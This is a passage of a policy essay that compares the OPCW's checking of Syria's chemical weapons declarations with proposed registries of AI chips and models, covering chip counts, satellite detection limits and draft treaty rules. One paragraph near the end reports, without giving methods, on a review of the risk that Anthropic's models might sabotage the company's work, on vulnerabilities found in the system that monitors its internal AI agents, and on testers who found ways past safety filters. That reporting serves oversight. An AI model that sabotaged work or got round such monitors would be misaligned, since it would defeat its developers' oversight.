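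| Did Syria convert and use up 2,000 chemical bombs? | Some chemical bombs survived. Nobody has said publicly whether they belonged to the 2,000. |
| Where did the weapons used in March 2017 come from? | Bombs of the same type turned up. The place where the sarin was made is still not public. |
| What explains the controlled chemical at Barzah? | Nothing published so far. |

Even if all 42 destroyed bombs came from the group of 2,000, they would be only about 2% of it. They were also empty, so they can't show what happened to the tonnes of mustard and nerve agent that Syria claimed to have used in research. That may be why the number of open issues stayed at 19 after the June amendments. Some of the finds may not belong to any of the 26 issues, which the team had raised mostly by testing what Syria had declared.

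The public record doesn't show whether the team already suspected these sites under Assad. Arias's statement shows that the OPCW suspected sites in the north-west six months before the May finds, and the inspectors went to the coast because they expected to find something. But by November 2025 the inspectors had spent months talking to the old programme's experts and reading its documents, so their suspicions may have come from those sources.

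In 2025, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, welcomed the OPCW's improving relations with Syria's new authorities in his *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*. In September 2026, however, Russia told the Security Council that it doubted the weapons found could be attributed to the former government without clear, verifiable evidence. It pointed out that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that some, including Islamic State, had used chemical weapons.

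The second point is true, and the OPCW has concluded that Islamic State used chemical weapons, but this doesn't explain these finds well. Aerial bombs are of little use to a group without aircraft, and the Latakia region was a stronghold of Assad's supporters. Russia has a stronger argument when it asks for evidence, because much of the OPCW's case relies on documents it has not released. Still, it is very hard to argue that the Secretariat invented its doubts to keep the file open now that Syria itself has declared another production facility.

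### A government that does not know what it has

The new authorities wanted to declare everything but told other member states that they had neither the money nor the expertise to do so alone, and the Secretariat agreed. They learned of some items, such as the cylinders near Aleppo, from the OPCW, which had heard about them from the old government's experts. According to the OPCW (2026), the Secretariat has since begun a full reassessment of the programme, including an inventory of all its sites, equipment and munitions. The Convention required Syria to provide that inventory in 2013.

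Some of the evidence is probably beyond recovery. Israel bombed military sites in Syria after Assad fell, and its foreign minister said the targets included remaining chemical weapons capabilities. The strikes may have kept weapons from armed groups, but they may also have destroyed munitions before anyone could count them. Further strikes in July 2025 forced the OPCW to postpone a visit. In May 2026, Katoub told the magazine Arms Control Today that the Israeli strikes were one of the obstacles, and that he did not believe Syria would ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

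## Can declarations to AI registries be checked?

The OPCW never had an independent record of what Syria had made, but a compute registry could have one of AI chips because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors recorded every new chip at the factory and followed it to a monitored site, they would only have to look for hidden capacity among chips that existed when the agreement began.

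### What treaty drafts would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts rules for that starting point. The proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. It would also require every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to sit in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would need approval before moving any chips.

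The draft also forbids governments from destroying AI chips without oversight. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. In Syria, inspectors could never confirm how much mustard agent an army unit had destroyed in 2012, and munition remnants that the government had agreed to keep ended up in a smelter. A rule against destruction would not have physically prevented either loss, but under the draft treaty missing chips would still count towards the government's total, which gives it a reason to look after them. Because the rule would apply only once the treaty was in force, a government could still claim to have scrapped 50,000 chips the year before the treaty took effect, and inspectors would have to check the claim against invoices and scrap dealers' records.

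The draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on challenge inspections, which the Convention makes very hard to block. Under the draft, a council must approve these inspections by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself, though each would still have its own intelligence services to monitor the other.

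Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Inspectors would also have to install the taps and sensors, so these would be of little use against an undeclared data centre.

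Syria's case is discouraging for the use of interviews to check declarations. Experts from the old chemical weapons programme told inspectors about the cylinders near Aleppo only after Assad fell. An engineer at an American data centre would have much less to fear from talking, but in a country that punishes leaks severely, interviews might work as poorly as they did in Syria under Assad.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by the access they need. Governments can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the suspect's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers require permission, and tracking or reporting by the chips requires special hardware. Most of the Declaration Assessment Team's work in Syria needed permission, and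 a dispute over one visa halted its visits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* offers the OPCW as a model, claiming that its system makes it "difficult for states to maintain covert chemical weapons programs without detection". Syria's case only partly supports this. Within about two years, samples and contradictory answers had given the OPCW strong grounds to think the declaration was wrong, but inspectors found the hidden weapons only after the Assad government had gone. The claim also relies partly on challenge inspections, which states have been unwilling to request.

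The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, shows how valuable early suspicion is. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff, and that it came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 through an opposition group, and international inspectors followed it up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the inspectors with uncovering Iran's undeclared facilities, but on this account they had help from the opposition group.

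Russia's vetoes in the UN Security Council protected Syria, and Wasil and colleagues also warn that an AI body that relies on others to punish violations could face the same deadlock. The warning is fair, but tougher penalties would probably not have settled most of the outstanding issues, since a cooperative government has not managed to close them either. Penalties would help more against refusals to admit inspectors or hand over records, because such refusals are easy to establish.

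### Counting the chips

Public data already allow a rough material balance for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who makes and owns the world's AI hardware.

| Frontier AI chips | Millions | What supports the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 | Makers' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press reports |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | Company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates |
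| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | Estimated sales to China, including Huawei's chips |
| Other owners | 3.36 | What remains: smaller known companies and unknown owners |

The last row is whatever remains after the others are counted, so the lower three rows necessarily add up to the first, apart from rounding. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million in the last two rows, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

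Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified sites holding about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. The other 17 million aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. But the public evidence for most of the world's chips is a record of sales.

The numbers in the table probably measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Its figure for China, just over 5%, also fits the table. The table's 20.2 million is therefore almost certainly a measure of computing power.

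An inspector in a data centre would count physical chips, not their equivalent in H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A registry that confused the two units could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 even if every declaration were honest.

Even if inspectors knew the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to within 1%, they could still be off by 202,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. In September 2024, a single site with 100,000, Colossus 1, was the largest AI data centre in the world by Epoch AI's figures. The actual uncertainty is much greater than 1%. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference equal to fourteen such clusters.

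Some of the mismatch would be innocent, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts a chip when the maker books the sale, which can be weeks or months before the chip is running in a data centre. One month of Broadcom's recent shipments comes to about 670,000 H100-equivalents, more than 3% of the total in the table.

Smuggling is less innocent and about the same size. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table's row for China excludes these chips. If the chipmakers reported selling them, the table presumably counts them under another owner, so the totals can balance even if the table is wrong about who has the chips.

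Customs records provide a second source. In October 2026 Epoch AI used them to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China. That estimate includes chips made there and is about twice the share in the ownership figures. The two estimates could both be right, because one concerns location and the other ownership, and they cover different periods. But a registry could investigate such gaps, much as the team in Syria followed up on an unexpected sample.

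The 20.2 million figure is also out of date. It matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, and the new capacity that chipmakers sell has been doubling every nine months. If inspectors began recording every new chip today and the total stock grew at that pace, existing chips would make up only about a sixth of the stock in two years. But they would still work, and a treaty that limits training would have to account for them.

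### How small a data centre inspectors could find

Where sales records fail, inspectors would have to find the data centre itself. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones are much harder to detect.

The limit is based on one open study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors could not entirely rule out a concealed one.

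Inspectors would have many more data centres to search if a registry included smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. For those above 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Searching a small share of these would do little to show that a registry was complete.

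Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations, which they estimate 16 H100s would take about two years to reach. At the same efficiency, a site with just under 10,000 H100s could break that treaty undetected in about 28 hours. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set the ceiling at 10²⁷, which the same site would need more than three years to reach.

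Scher and colleagues don't expect satellites to find every undeclared data centre. They think finding those with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. For the smaller ones, they would have each government search its own territory using police, sales records and interviews with technicians, while international inspectors oversee the work.

### What developers report about their models

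Developers would declare different facts to a model registry, and governments already collect some of them. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories promise to document each model, including its training process, computing resources and energy use, and to keep old versions of the document for ten years. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation to check compliance. Signatories also promise to give the office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

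American state laws also require reports on models that companies use internally, for instance to write code or do AI research. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use and to submit quarterly summaries, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists New York's RAISE Act among the rules that require private periodic reports to regulators.

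Charnock and colleagues found that neither the European code nor the Californian law specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists what a declaration must contain, so inspectors can tell when something is missing. A regulator with no such list will struggle to call a developer's report incomplete. Charnock and colleagues suggest some items to include, such as how long the models run without human steering and what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews.

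A registry needs to cover internal models to be complete, because a developer may use one for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If developers have to register a model only before public release, as *AI Model Registries* proposed, the registry could miss the model while it is used internally, or altogether if it is never released.

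Outsiders have begun to check some of what developers report. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, internal documents about the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and answered METR's questions. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States used non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters to find ways past them, and the companies then strengthened their safeguards.

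These checks show that a few weeks of access can reveal faults a developer has missed. In each case, though, the company let the outsiders in and supplied what they examined. The checks therefore tested the accuracy of what the company had disclosed, and were not designed to find models it hadn't mentioned. The Declaration Assessment Team at least had a legal right to enter any site.

### Why a model is harder to check than a chip

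An inspector can discover that chips are missing from a data centre by counting them. A trained model is a file of numbers, and copying it leaves the original in place, so finding the declared file doesn't show how many copies exist elsewhere. Deleting the file needn't leave a lasting trace, whereas soil at al-Sayed still held the ingredients of sarin years after the spill that Syria described. Computer logs may record that a model existed, but the developer keeps them and could destroy them, as Syria said it had destroyed documents.

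Baker and colleagues call for an account of the work done by known data centres, which is the nearest thing to a material balance for models. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for 30 days at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the operator could explain 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be 2.6 × 10²⁴, more than twice what the draft treaty allows for training a model.

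Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether it produces the model the developer described. That would be a good test of a registry entry, but it would not reveal a model trained on undeclared chips or copied from another company. A model registry can therefore be only as complete as the compute registry behind it, and perhaps less so.

### Companies, courts and governments

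Syria was a dictatorship at war, while most AI developers are companies that answer to courts. This is a serious objection to the comparison, at least for a national registry. A regulator can demand sales records, fine a company for a false entry and question former employees who have no reason to fear for their lives. It also has few companies to check, since Epoch AI estimates that five American firms own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. These firms would have far more to lose than to gain by hiding a data centre from their own government.

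The smuggling figures are a reason not to take this too far. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents seem to have reached China even though American export controls are law. Smugglers may be a poor guide to how Google or Microsoft would behave, but a registry would also have to cover small dealers and resellers.

Honest companies will also make mistakes. Several firms may jointly own a data centre, and many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, so it isn't always obvious who should report what. Even Syria's new government, which wanted to declare everything, didn't know all it had. A regulator should expect many corrections in the first years and shouldn't treat each one as a sign of fraud.

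The objection is much weaker for an international registry, where governments make the declarations. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. That country would control the police who look for undeclared chips, the courts that punish false entries, and foreign inspectors' visas. Even in peacetime, inspectors would depend on the government they were checking, as the OPCW did in Damascus.
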